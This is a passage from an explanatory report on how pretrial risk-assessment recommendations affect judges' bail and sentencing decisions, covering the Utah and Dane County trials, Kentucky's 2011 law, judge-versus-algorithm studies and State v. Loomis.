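Utah's trial is part of the same series, run by the Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School, and covered Davis, Morgan, Utah and Weber counties. Salt Lake County had already used a local instrument for five years. The Lab's *A2J PSA RCT Update* (2018) describes a plan for a different test there, in which some judges would receive defendants' interview answers along with the PSA, to see whether the answers improved outcomes.

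The trial in the four counties assigned defendants rather than cases, so a person whose judge received the PSA after one arrest stayed in the same group after any later arrest. *Triage Score* analyzes 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges decide from an online file without a hearing, so the recommendation could not influence them through a lawyer, and defendants could not know whether the judge had seen it.

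| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | Release on recognizance | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Something stricter | Cash bail | 29.0% | 30.3% |
| Release on recognizance | Cash bail | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Something stricter | Release on recognizance | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Agreement rate | | 42.3% | 48.3% |

The figures in the second row are 100 percent minus the other three cells. The agreement rate rose by 6.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points if each case is treated as independent. Dane County's commissioners agreed with the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases and Utah's judges in 48.3 percent, but the printout changed both groups' decisions by nearly the same amount. The agreement rates alone might have led a researcher to conclude that the PSA was far more influential in Wisconsin.

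Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. When it recommended release on recognizance, judges who had not seen the recommendation ordered such release 20 percent of the time. Judges who had seen it did so 28 percent of the time and set cash bail in the other 72 percent of cases. When the recommendation was stricter, seeing it made no clear difference. The PSA therefore made Utah's judges more lenient overall, whereas in Dane County it moved decisions toward leniency and harshness about equally.

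The Utah agreement rates also use a loose definition of agreement. Utah's published matrix recommends either release on recognizance or release with conditions, never cash bail. If the trial courts used that matrix throughout, judges in the second row did not follow the recommendation when they set cash bail, and agreed only that release on recognizance was too lenient. With that row excluded, the agreement rate is 13 percent without the PSA and 18 percent with it, and the effect falls from 6.0 points to 4.7.

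The extra releases did not lead to a clear rise in crime. Across the four kinds of case in *Triage Score* combined, about 16 percent of defendants whose judges had no PSA had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with about 17 percent of those whose judges had one. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

*Triage Score* also finds that whether the judges who saw the PSA made better decisions depends on how heavily one weighs each outcome. It counts cash bail and new crimes as harms, each with its own weight, and adds a penalty for regret, such as when a judge sets bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The more heavily one weighs cash bail, the more the comparison favors the judges who saw the PSA, since they used it less. With some other weights, the data cannot establish which group's decisions were better.

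### A new recommendation with the same forecast in Kentucky

Both trials put the scores, the recommendation and a summary of the record on one printout, so they cannot separate the effects of the three.

Kentucky's June 2011 law advised judges against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing the scoring, which makes the recommendation's effect easier to isolate. A judge who disagreed only had to give a reason, which could be as short as saying "flight risk" over the telephone.

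The legislature was asking for a large change in practice. Ninety percent of defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent of defendants without money bail. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a recommendation matching existing practice would have applied to scores below 4 rather than below 14.

Albright studied about 131,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. High-risk defendants received no recommendation before or after the law, so they serve as a comparison group to account for other statewide changes. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a starting rate of 31 percent.

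Some of this increase may have come from the forecast rather than the recommendation. Before the law, officers and judges could leave the risk level out of the telephone call. Afterward they had to discuss it, so some judges may have started using the forecast just when the recommendation was introduced.

To isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants on either side of the cutoff at 14 points. After the law, defendants who scored 13 were 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail than those who scored 14. But they also had the milder label "moderate" and were less likely to have a prior felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap in release rates was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation.

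The last correction uses the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides, so any jump reflects the label alone. The jump was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 percent, the recommendation's effect at the 14-point cutoff was between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent, but the recommendation changed the decision for only about one borderline defendant in twenty.

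The recommendation also affected defendants any judge could already see were low risk. Some defendants faced only misdemeanor charges and had a risk score of zero, with no earlier convictions, missed court dates or open cases. Before the law, judges released 66 percent of this group without money bail, and the law raised that share by about 15 percentage points. This is probably the best evidence that a recommendation can change a decision without giving the judge any new information about the defendant.

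### Why a recommendation can matter without new information

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame. If a release that the legislature recommended goes wrong, the legislature shares the blame. In a simple version of the model, the judge sets money bail when

p × B > d × J,

where p is the chance of misconduct after release without money bail, B is the blame the judge would suffer for it, d is the chance that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and J is what it costs the judge to jail someone.

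Suppose a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, and money bail has a 50 percent chance of keeping this person in jail. If the judge counts being blamed for misconduct as a harm of 10 units and jailing someone as a harm of 3, the expected harm from blame (0.2 × 10 = 2) is greater than the expected harm from jailing (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), so the judge sets money bail. If a recommendation to release reduces the blame to 7 units, the expected harm from blame falls to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20 percent.

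The explanation fits what judges told Esthappan about their fear of bad publicity. Albright also cites New York judges who said in court that they released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man freed on low bail committed a killing, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the bail was out of line with the man's risk assessment.

Still, the Kentucky data do not show that blame was the reason. They suggest that recommendations do more than inform judges, but they would look much the same if judges felt obliged to respect the legislature, took the recommendation as a sign of what other judges would do, or did not want to give a reason for refusing it. The reason matters for ratification, because a judge who responds to lower political risk is still making a choice, while one who thinks the law expects obedience may not be.

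### Which judges followed, and for how long

Judges across Kentucky received the same recommendation for the same score, but their responses differed by the defendant's race. Albright's 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* estimates that the law increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. These estimates do not include the later correction for newly used risk levels. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores were released without money bail at similar rates, but afterward the rate was 10 points higher for white defendants.

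Most of the racial gap in the effect arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When the analysis allows each judge to respond differently to the law, the gap shrinks by about three-quarters and is no longer statistically significant. The share of defendants who are Black is below 5 percent in more than half of Kentucky's counties and above 30 percent in a handful. For every 10-point increase in the share of Black defendants a judge saw, the judge's response to the recommendation was about 4 points weaker.

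The recommendation made outcomes less uniform because judges could ignore it, and those who did were concentrated in particular counties. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed counties may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. These counties may also differ in other ways, such as how experienced their judges are or how competitive their judicial elections are.

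Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) was the first study of the law. She found that judges changed their bail decisions markedly at first, then drifted back toward their old habits. The number of people released before trial rose only slightly, probably in part because some defendants would have paid bail anyway. She found no remaining change in racial disparities once she allowed for separate trends in different courts, which fits the finding that the gap arose mostly from differences between judges.

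The recommendation stayed the same while judges' response to it weakened, which is hard to explain if judges simply approve whatever recommendation they receive. As in Virginia, judges may have responded at first because the recommendation was new. They may also have learned when they could safely ignore it.

### Why some estimates are larger than others

Angelova and colleagues found that the release rate in the mid-Atlantic city falls by nearly 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation switches from release to detention, even though defendants just above and just below the cutoff have almost the same predicted risk. At first sight, the recommendation has far more influence here than researchers found in either trial.

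| Place and defendants | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, all cases | PSA shown or withheld | 5.6 points more agreement |
| Dane County, score of 5 for new criminal activity | PSA shown or withheld | 13 points fewer signature bonds |
| Utah, first arrests | PSA shown or withheld | 6.0 points more agreement |
| Kentucky, low and moderate risk | Before and after the law, relative to high risk | 15 points more release without money bail |
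| Kentucky, at the cutoff | Recommendation to release or no recommendation | 4.6 to 6.2 points more release without money bail |
| Mid-Atlantic city, at the cutoff | Recommendation to release or to detain | Nearly 14 points less release |

The results differ partly because the studies compare different things. The mid-Atlantic cutoff separates defendants recommended for detention from those recommended for release, so the fall there combines the effects of both recommendations. The trials compared a recommendation with no recommendation. In Dane County, recommending cash bail raised its use by about 8 points, and recommending a signature bond lowered the use of cash bail by between 3 and 4. The gap between the two is nearly 12 points, which is close to the mid-Atlantic result.

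The average over all cases also includes many defendants whose outcome was never in doubt. A first-time shoplifter would probably have received a signature bond with or without the PSA. Researchers who study defendants near a cutoff are looking at cases that are more likely to be close, although judges may consider different cases close.

The 14-point mid-Atlantic jump may also include other effects besides the recommendation's. In Kentucky, the raw jump at the cutoff after the law was 12.7 points, but about half of it was there before the recommendation existed. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' mid-Atlantic study saw risk scores as well as the recommendation, so if a printed score changes at the same cutoff, some of the 14 points may be a response to the score.

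Kentucky's 15-point change looks large partly because the recommendation contradicted so much of what judges were doing. They had been imposing money bail or detention on about 69 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants, so the law eliminated about 22 percent of the decisions that went against its recommendation. The equivalent figures are 19 percent in Dane County and 10 percent in Utah. By this measure, the gap between Kentucky and Dane County nearly disappears, even though Kentucky's figure includes the effect of making judges consider the forecast. Utah's low figure shows that wide disagreement does not by itself make a recommendation more influential. Kentucky's recommendation was backed by a statute, and judges had to give a reason for rejecting it, which may have given it more influence than a printout in an online file.

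The trials could also understate how much an instrument changes a court over time. The same commissioners in Dane County saw the PSA in about half their cases. After a few months, they would have known that two recent missed court dates produce a high score, and they may have applied this knowledge to defendants whose PSA they did not see. Decisions in both groups would then have moved toward the recommendation, and comparing the groups would have missed the shift they shared. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) examines a related problem. It uses the Dane County data to simulate other ways of assigning the PSA and calculates how much the estimated effect would change.

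A before-and-after study such as Albright's can capture this kind of learning, but also other changes that happened at the same time. Kentucky's law, about 150 pages long, also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors. Albright removed those offenses from the data and found no sign that the groups had been diverging before June 2011, but had fewer than three months of earlier cases to check.

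None of these designs can rule out that a few judges approve nearly every recommendation. If one commissioner in five in Dane County had signed every recommendation without reading it while the others ignored the PSA, the average effect would have been about 6 points, almost exactly what the trial found. Researchers would need separate results for each commissioner, with enough cases to distinguish a habit from chance, to tell that court apart from one where every commissioner gives the PSA a little weight.

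## Whether departures make decisions more accurate

A judge who departs from a recommendation may be wrong to do so. A judge who jails someone against a recommendation to release may have spotted a danger that the instrument did not detect, or may have mistaken a harmless person for a dangerous one. If most departures are mistakes, a judge who approved every recommendation unread would get better results than a conscientious colleague who sometimes departed from them.

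### Why some mistakes stay hidden

To compare a judge with an algorithm, researchers need to know how each defendant would behave if released. They can't observe this for defendants who are jailed, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and an algorithm would also release 80, but not exactly the same people. Researchers can't observe how the people released only by the algorithm would have behaved, because the judge jailed them.

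| Who would release them | Defendants | Cases of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 | 7 |
| Only the judge | 10 | 5 |
| Only the algorithm | 10 | Unknown, from 0 to 10 |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown, but the same for both |

The judge's releases led to 12 cases of misconduct. The algorithm's would have led to 7, plus one for each of the 10 people in the third row who would have misbehaved, for a total of 7 to 17. That total is lower than the judge's if fewer than 5 of those 10 people would have misbehaved, and higher if more than 5 would have.

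The judge may have jailed the 10 for a reason the algorithm didn't know about, such as a threat to a witness, so researchers can't safely assume that they would have behaved like the 70 whom both would release. That assumption would add one case and put the algorithm clearly ahead, with 8 cases to the judge's 12. But it would also treat the judge's extra information as worthless, when researchers are trying to find out whether it is.

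Not knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released is just as serious a problem in real data. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues first assumed that every jailed defendant would have behaved perfectly, and then that every one would have misbehaved. Between those extremes, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98 percent.

### How lenient judges fill the gap

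Judges in that city worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at about the same time and place faced a strict or a lenient judge by chance. Lenient judges released some people whom strict judges would have jailed, and the behavior of those people suggests what the strict judges' detainees would have done if released.

Suppose three judges see similar groups of defendants with low risk scores. One releases 80 percent of them, and 12 percent of those released misbehave. Another releases 90 percent, with 13 percent misbehaving, and the third releases 95 percent, with 13.5 percent misbehaving. The misconduct rate rises 1 percentage point for every 10-point increase in the release rate. If that pattern continues, a judge who released everyone would see 14 percent misbehave. That is also the estimate for an algorithm that releases everyone with such scores.

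Angelova and colleagues drew this kind of line at several score cutoffs. The algorithm recommended releasing 84.5 percent of defendants. The researchers estimate that 13.8 percent of that group would have missed court or been arrested again, compared with 14.7 percent of all defendants.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

effect of the judge's discretion = M − A(R).

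R is the share of defendants the judge releases, and M is the share of those released who misbehave. A(R) is the estimated misconduct rate if the algorithm released the same share, starting with the lowest scores. If a judge releases 84.5 percent of defendants and 16 percent of those released misbehave, compared with an estimated 13.8 percent under the algorithm, the judge does 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

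Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from leniency. Some judges depart from recommendations only because they want to release more or fewer people than the algorithm's designers did. If such a judge ranks defendants by risk as the algorithm does, the comparison will show no difference in accuracy. A judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by disagreeing with it about which defendants are riskier.

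The method depends on the line staying straight in the last stretch before 100 percent, where there may be few judges or none. That stretch is short for low-risk defendants, because many judges released nearly all of them. Angelova and colleagues found that their main result barely changed when they instead stopped the line at the most lenient judge and made best- and worst-case assumptions about the few defendants left.

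### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

The 62 judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent of the average rate, compared with using the algorithm alone at the judges' existing release rates. An estimated 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than releasing the same share of defendants at random.

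These detailed figures come from the 2023 working paper. In the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, Angelova and colleagues report the same 90 and 10 percent and again find that most judges' departures were no better than random. The comparison with a lottery is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm, with a margin of error from about 40 to 97 percent of judges. The share who did worse than the algorithm is very unlikely to be below three-quarters.

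Among the defendants judges released, 15.9 percent misbehaved, which is more than the 14.7 percent estimated for all defendants, including those in jail. On these figures, the people in jail were on average less likely to misbehave than the people judges released. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of cases, because more people would have been free to misbehave. Judges released 83 percent of defendants, which works out at about 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants, compared with nearly 15 if they had released everyone.

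Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that the judges' results largely persisted, so bad luck does not explain them. A judge who was 1 point further behind the algorithm than another judge in the earlier half was, on average, about 0.7 points further behind in the later half. Most estimates for individual judges are still too imprecise to show which judges are good, so a chief judge could not use them to decide whose departures to trust.

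The city's instrument was a simple point system, so a better algorithm might have widened the gap. Angelova and colleagues used machine learning to build one from the same facts. It cut misconduct by a further 0.4 points and raised the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm to 95 percent.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a group very likely to do worse than the algorithm and a stronger group of everyone else. Compared with the algorithm, the weaker group raised misconduct by an average of 3.5 points, and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5.

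The stronger judges departed from the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. The two groups also showed no detectable difference in experience, sex, race, party, law degrees or past work as prosecutors. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, though the margin of error is nearly as large as the estimate.

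Since the groups treated the recorded facts alike, the difference probably lies in how they used other information. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a model to imitate each group's release decisions using only the facts the algorithm had. The stronger judges did better than the model of their decisions, so the extra information seems to have helped them. The weaker judges would have made fewer mistakes by following their model, which applied their usual habits without adjusting for the other details of each case.

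Some of those adjustments appear in the records. Weaker judges were less willing than stronger ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or who had raised a pretrial officer's concern, both of which did predict misconduct.

The weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same risk score. To set money bail, a judge must also predict what the defendant can pay, and the report the judge received contained nothing about income. A judge who guesses wrong may jail a safe person who is poor or free a dangerous person who can pay. The stronger judges more often used supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from a victim.

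A small survey of 28 of the judges is consistent with this. When deciding on money bail, stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographics, mainly race.

The weaker judges exercised their own judgment rather than simply ratifying the recommendations. They departed as often as the stronger judges and seem to have paid attention to details of the individual case, but this made their decisions worse. A judge who knew this about herself could deliberately choose to follow the recommendation. But judges have little chance of finding out, because nobody can show them what the defendants they detained would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts give judges regular feedback on the released defendants who got into trouble.

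### When another case changes the decision

Judges sometimes hear a case in which a defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime. Usually a different judge had ordered the release. The case is shocking, but judges can learn almost nothing from it about the next defendant.

Release rates still fell by 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, while the stronger judges' release rate hardly changed. The shock mostly led judges to depart harshly, jailing people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. The remaining releases were not detectably safer, though the margin of error for that result is about 5 points either way. The release rate fell by 10 points for nonwhite defendants, while the drop for white defendants was less than 1 point and could be chance.

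In each of these detentions, the judge departed from the algorithm partly because of what another judge's defendant had done. In court records, the detention looks like independent judgment. A court that counted departures as proof of human control would have recorded more control after each violent arrest.

Judges can also agree with the algorithm more often for equally poor reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and misconduct changed little. This matches what judges told Esthappan about their fear of releasing the wrong person.

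### Earlier evidence from New York

The best-known comparison of judges and algorithms came from New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a machine-learning algorithm to predict missed court dates, the main risk that bail judges had to consider under New York law. They also used differences in leniency between judges, but without assuming a linear relationship. Starting with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, they had the algorithm choose which ones to jail until the release rate fell to that of a stricter judge. Because all of these defendants had been released, the researchers knew whether each one had missed a court date.

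In their citywide simulation, the algorithm could have cut misconduct by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jailed up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no more misconduct. The algorithm decides every case in the simulation, so these figures do not measure what happens when a judge receives the forecast and may ignore it.

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, applied a more cautious test to New York judges. A judge who releases risky people may be more reluctant to jail people than other judges are, or may know something that isn't in the file. Rambachan therefore counted a judge as mistaken only if no such explanation, within the limits his test allowed, could account for the pattern of decisions. At least 20 percent of judges failed. This figure measures something narrower than the 90 percent in the mid-Atlantic city, because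 a judge can pass Rambachan's test and still do slightly worse than an algorithm on average.

### The opposite result in Dane County

The Dane County trial seems to contradict all this. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the trial's data to compare the commissioner's decisions without the PSA printout, the commissioner's decisions with it, and the PSA's recommendations alone.

In that paper, a decision is wrong if the commissioner orders a signature bond and the defendant then misbehaves, or orders cash bail for someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. Researchers can't observe the second type of error because of the selective labels problem. But because the trial assigned the printout at random, the share of defendants who would have behaved well on a signature bond should be about the same with and without it. Each of these defendants gets either a signature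 bond, in which case researchers can observe the good behavior, or needless cash bail. So if the printout raises the share of all defendants who get a signature bond and behave well by 2 points, it must lower the share who get needless cash bail by 2 points.

The printout moved commissioners toward the recommendation but, by this test, made no detectable difference to how accurately they predicted who would be arrested again.

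Following the PSA's recommendations alone would have produced clearly more needless cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did. In cases decided without the printout, commissioners gave signature bonds to 195 defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, and set cash bail for 89 for whom it recommended a signature bond. Following the PSA would have spared at most 89 people needless bail, even if none of them would have been arrested again. It would also have imposed needless bail on everyone among the 195 who had no new arrest. The PSA therefore does worse unless at least 106 of the 195, or 54 percent, were arrested again, and only about 25 percent of all defendants in the study were. The paper's own calculation also uses the cases decided with the printout and accounts for chance.

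Whether the PSA made more errors in total depends on which outcome is measured. The 2024 version of the paper reports significantly more errors for missed court dates and new violent arrests. For new arrests of any kind, the published version finds a clear difference in total errors for nonwhite defendants but not for defendants overall.

The answer also depends on how bad each error is. Let N be the share of defendants who get a signature bond and have a new arrest, P the share who get needless cash bail, and w the weight on needless bail. The total harm is then

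N + w × P.

The commissioners were clearly better than the PSA if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest (w ≥ 1.78). Many people would set w lower, and at those weights the data don't clearly show which was better. The data didn't clearly favor the PSA at any weight between 0.01 and 100.

These results come from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and the paper presents them as an illustration of its method, not as the trial's final findings. The paper also reports that Llama 3, a 2024 language model, was harsher than the commissioners. Later models are much stronger, so this result is now mainly of historical interest.

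### How both results can be true

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the answer.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | A local one, which the city tested on its own defendants and updated several times | The PSA, with the same points everywhere and a local matrix |
| What the judge knows | A written report, usually with no argument before the decision | A police statement, plus what lawyers say at a live hearing |
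| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Strictness | The algorithm releases the same share as the judge | The PSA recommends cash bail in 36% of cases, and commissioners acting alone set it in 25% |
| Measure of error | Misconduct among released defendants | Needless cash bail, and misconduct after a signature bond |

Strictness probably matters most. A rule that calls for cash bail in 36 percent of cases will usually lead to more needless bail than a person who sets it in 25 percent, even if the rule ranks defendants well. Angelova and colleagues designed their comparison to remove this difference, while the Dane County comparison takes the PSA's recommendations as they are. Part of the commissioners' advantage may therefore come from a more sensible cutoff. Local officials chose the PSA's cutoff and could have changed it.

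The hearing may matter too. Facts from the defense could make departures in Dane County more accurate, but neither study tested this directly.

The studies also found that, in both places, having a judge and an algorithm work together did not guarantee better decisions. The typical mid-Atlantic judge, who saw the recommendation, did worse than the algorithm alone, and the Dane County commissioners did no better with the PSA than without it. The Dane County paper found that the best rule was to show the printout only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, which would have lowered the error rate by about 1 percentage point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the wider evidence on judges against algorithms as mixed. Experiments simplify what a judge can see, and studies of real courts have to estimate outcomes that never happened.

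### What closer compliance would do

Courts that keep human judges need to know what would happen if those judges followed recommendations more often. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND report by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), compared judges who followed recommendations at different rates. When the risk assessment recommended release, 15 percent of judges followed it less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed it more than 70 percent.

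Judges who followed recommendations at a high rate released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed them at a low rate, but the share of defendants who reoffended was no different. Racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more often. RAND concludes that if the low-compliance judges followed recommendations more often, courts could release more people and reduce these disparities without harming public safety.

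Judges' departures often came from penalizing a defendant's criminal record and the grade of the charge more heavily than the instrument did. The instrument had usually counted the record already, so a judge who penalizes it further may be counting it twice. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped to predict how often the judge followed the instrument, but they left half of the variation between judges unexplained. It therefore matters a great deal which judge a defendant gets, for reasons that have little to do with the defendant.

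RAND's prediction assumes that judges who are reluctant to follow release recommendations would get the same results as willing judges if they followed them more often. That is plausible if the two groups see similar defendants, but less so if their districts differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The compliance rates also cover only recommendations to release, so they are not evidence that judges should follow recommendations to detain more often.

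### Whether accuracy is the right test

All these studies measure a decision by whether it correctly sorts people by future misconduct. That test is too narrow for sentencing. If a Virginia judge spares a young thief for being less blameworthy, a later theft does not show that the judge was wrong. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of discretion is difficult to judge wherever the law allows several aims, and they give sentencing as an example.

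They reply that, for bail, the law in the mid-Atlantic city allows only one aim. It directs judges to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests to a minimum, and to consider other facts only as evidence of those risks. Suppose a judge releases a risky defendant because she has small children and jails a safer one who has none. The study counts that as poor prediction, though the judge may have predicted both risks accurately and acted out of mercy. The city's law does not permit mercy as a reason for release.

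Even when the law sets a narrow aim, judges can disagree about which misconduct matters. A judge who lets several people miss hearings in order to prevent one shooting would look bad if every failure counted the same. Angelova and colleagues therefore weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, and 91 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. In case judges were deliberately favoring some defendants, they also looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. At least 74 percent of judges did worse in every group.

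Arrests partly reflect policing, so they are a doubtful test of whether a judge or an algorithm better recognizes danger. Suppose two men are equally likely to carry drugs, but police search one of them far more often. A judge who treats them alike will look less accurate than an algorithm that correctly predicts more arrests for the man police search more. Part of an algorithm's measured advantage could therefore come from predicting whom police will search.

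Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates and when they counted only violent arrests. The New York comparison also used missed court dates. Biased policing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between judges and algorithms, though it may inflate the part that comes from minor arrests.

*Triage Score* argues that risk scores ignore what an intervention would change, and this objection also applies to these tests of accuracy. Suppose a court can set bail for only one of two defendants.

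| | Chance of a new arrest without bail | Chance with bail | Arrests prevented per 100 such people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant A | 40% | 38% | 2 |
| Defendant B | 25% | 5% | 20 |

A judge who followed the score would set bail for defendant A, who is riskier. Bail does far more good with defendant B, but a judge who chose B would count as the worse forecaster under the usual test of accuracy. That judge would have an excellent reason to depart from the recommendation if judges can tell who responds to bail, but none of these studies shows that they can.

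The objection is strongest for Dane County, where judges were deciding on cash bail and many people given cash bail still go home. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* acknowledges this limitation. The objection is weaker for the mid-Atlantic comparison of release and detention, because a person in jail can hardly miss court or commit a crime in the city. Until the case ends, the risk on release is therefore a fair measure of what detention would prevent.

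Studies that follow defendants only until their cases close miss any harm that detention causes later. If a man loses his job because he was jailed and starts stealing a year later, after his case has closed, his detention will look harmless in the study. An algorithm trained on data from the same period will also leave out that harm. A judge who releases him so he can keep his job may prevent a later crime that neither the study nor the score would count.

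## State v. Loomis and what an appeal court can check

Researchers can compare thousands of decisions, but an appeal court usually has to decide whether a judge used a risk score properly from one defendant's file and the judge's stated reasons. Wisconsin's supreme court faced this problem in *State v. Loomis*, the best-known American ruling on risk scores. In July 2016 all seven justices agreed that a sentencing judge may consider a COMPAS score, provided it is not the determinative factor, meaning one that settles the decision by itself.

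### The case

After a drive-by shooting in La Crosse in February 2013, prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five crimes, alleging that he had driven the car. Loomis denied any part in the shooting and said he had driven the car only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three, but the plea deal let the judge consider them when choosing a sentence, up to the maximum for the two convictions.

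Justice Ann Walsh Bradley's majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) sets out the facts in paragraphs 11 to 28. The presentence report came with a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three bars of its chart. The report also included a warning from the state's Department of Corrections that risk scores were not intended to determine the severity of a sentence or whether someone goes to prison.

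At the sentencing in August 2013, the prosecutor cited all three scores. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that COMPAS identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community". Horne said he was "ruling out probation because of the seriousness of the crime" and because Loomis's history, his history on supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized" suggested that he was extremely likely to reoffend. The two sentences came to six years of initial confinement and five years of supervision. The two charges carried up to seventeen and a half years, though some summaries say Loomis received the maximum.

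Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. In January 2015, almost 17 months after the sentencing, Horne heard testimony from David Thompson, a forensic psychologist, who said courts should not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone. Horne refused, saying he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his own findings and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it.

### Three due process claims

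Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, in three ways. One was that the company's secrecy kept him from checking his score's accuracy. His lawyer, Michael Rosenberg (2015), in *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which the US Supreme Court overturned a death sentence that a judge had based partly on a report the defense could not fully see. Rosenberg argued that a defendant who sees only a COMPAS score is like someone who can read a report's recommendation but not the findings behind it.

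In paragraphs 53 to 56, Bradley replies that Loomis saw everything the judge saw. His COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal record, including twelve arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could correct a wrong answer, or use other facts to argue that the score was mistaken.

Loomis could therefore check the recorded facts, but not what the software did with them. Thompson, the only expert in the case, testified that the risk bars depended only on age at first offense, current age and criminal history. The state's lawyers, Schimel and Remington (2016), called this incorrect in *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent*, citing the company's own guide, which also lists criminal associates, drug involvement and problems with work or education. Loomis's report listed only 21 of the questionnaire's 137 items. The federal government's lawyers, Wall, Blanco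 and colleagues (2017), noted in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* that the record did not show whether the report included everything that went into his scores, though they added that Loomis had not complained of being unable to get the rest.

Schimel and Remington argued that researchers can test COMPAS without the formula, by following people after release and comparing their scores with whether they reoffend. They were right about average accuracy, which researchers have tested this way, but such a study cannot show whether the software scored one particular man correctly. Nobody had completed such a study for Wisconsin, and Bradley found mixed results elsewhere. A New York study found the recidivism scale satisfactory. In California, a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's prisoners, while a 2010 study found that the general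 scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not. Bradley declined to judge the science and required warnings instead.

Loomis also claimed a right to a sentence based on his own character and crime rather than on statistics about other people. Thompson offered the analogy that even if 95 percent of defendants who go to trial are found guilty, a court can't skip the next defendant's trial on the grounds that he is 95 percent likely to be guilty.

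Bradley accepts much of this. In paragraph 69 she notes that a person who is young and unemployed, was first arrested early and has failed on supervision will score medium or high for violence without ever having committed a violent offense. She agrees that a determinative score would raise due process problems, but answers that the judge can disagree with the score. The Department of Corrections predicts that its staff will disagree with an instrument such as COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, because of circumstances the instrument does not capture, and the company's guide encourages staff to override the score when appropriate. Bradley expects judges to use the same discretion.

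The 10 percent figure is a forecast of how often corrections staff will disagree with a score, and does not measure how often judges do. It could still serve as a rough test, since a judge who accepted every score in several hundred cases would probably be missing some exceptions. But COMPAS does not recommend a sentence, so a court cannot easily count how often a judge departs from the score. An appeal also concerns only one sentence, and the judge may well have been right to accept the score in that case.

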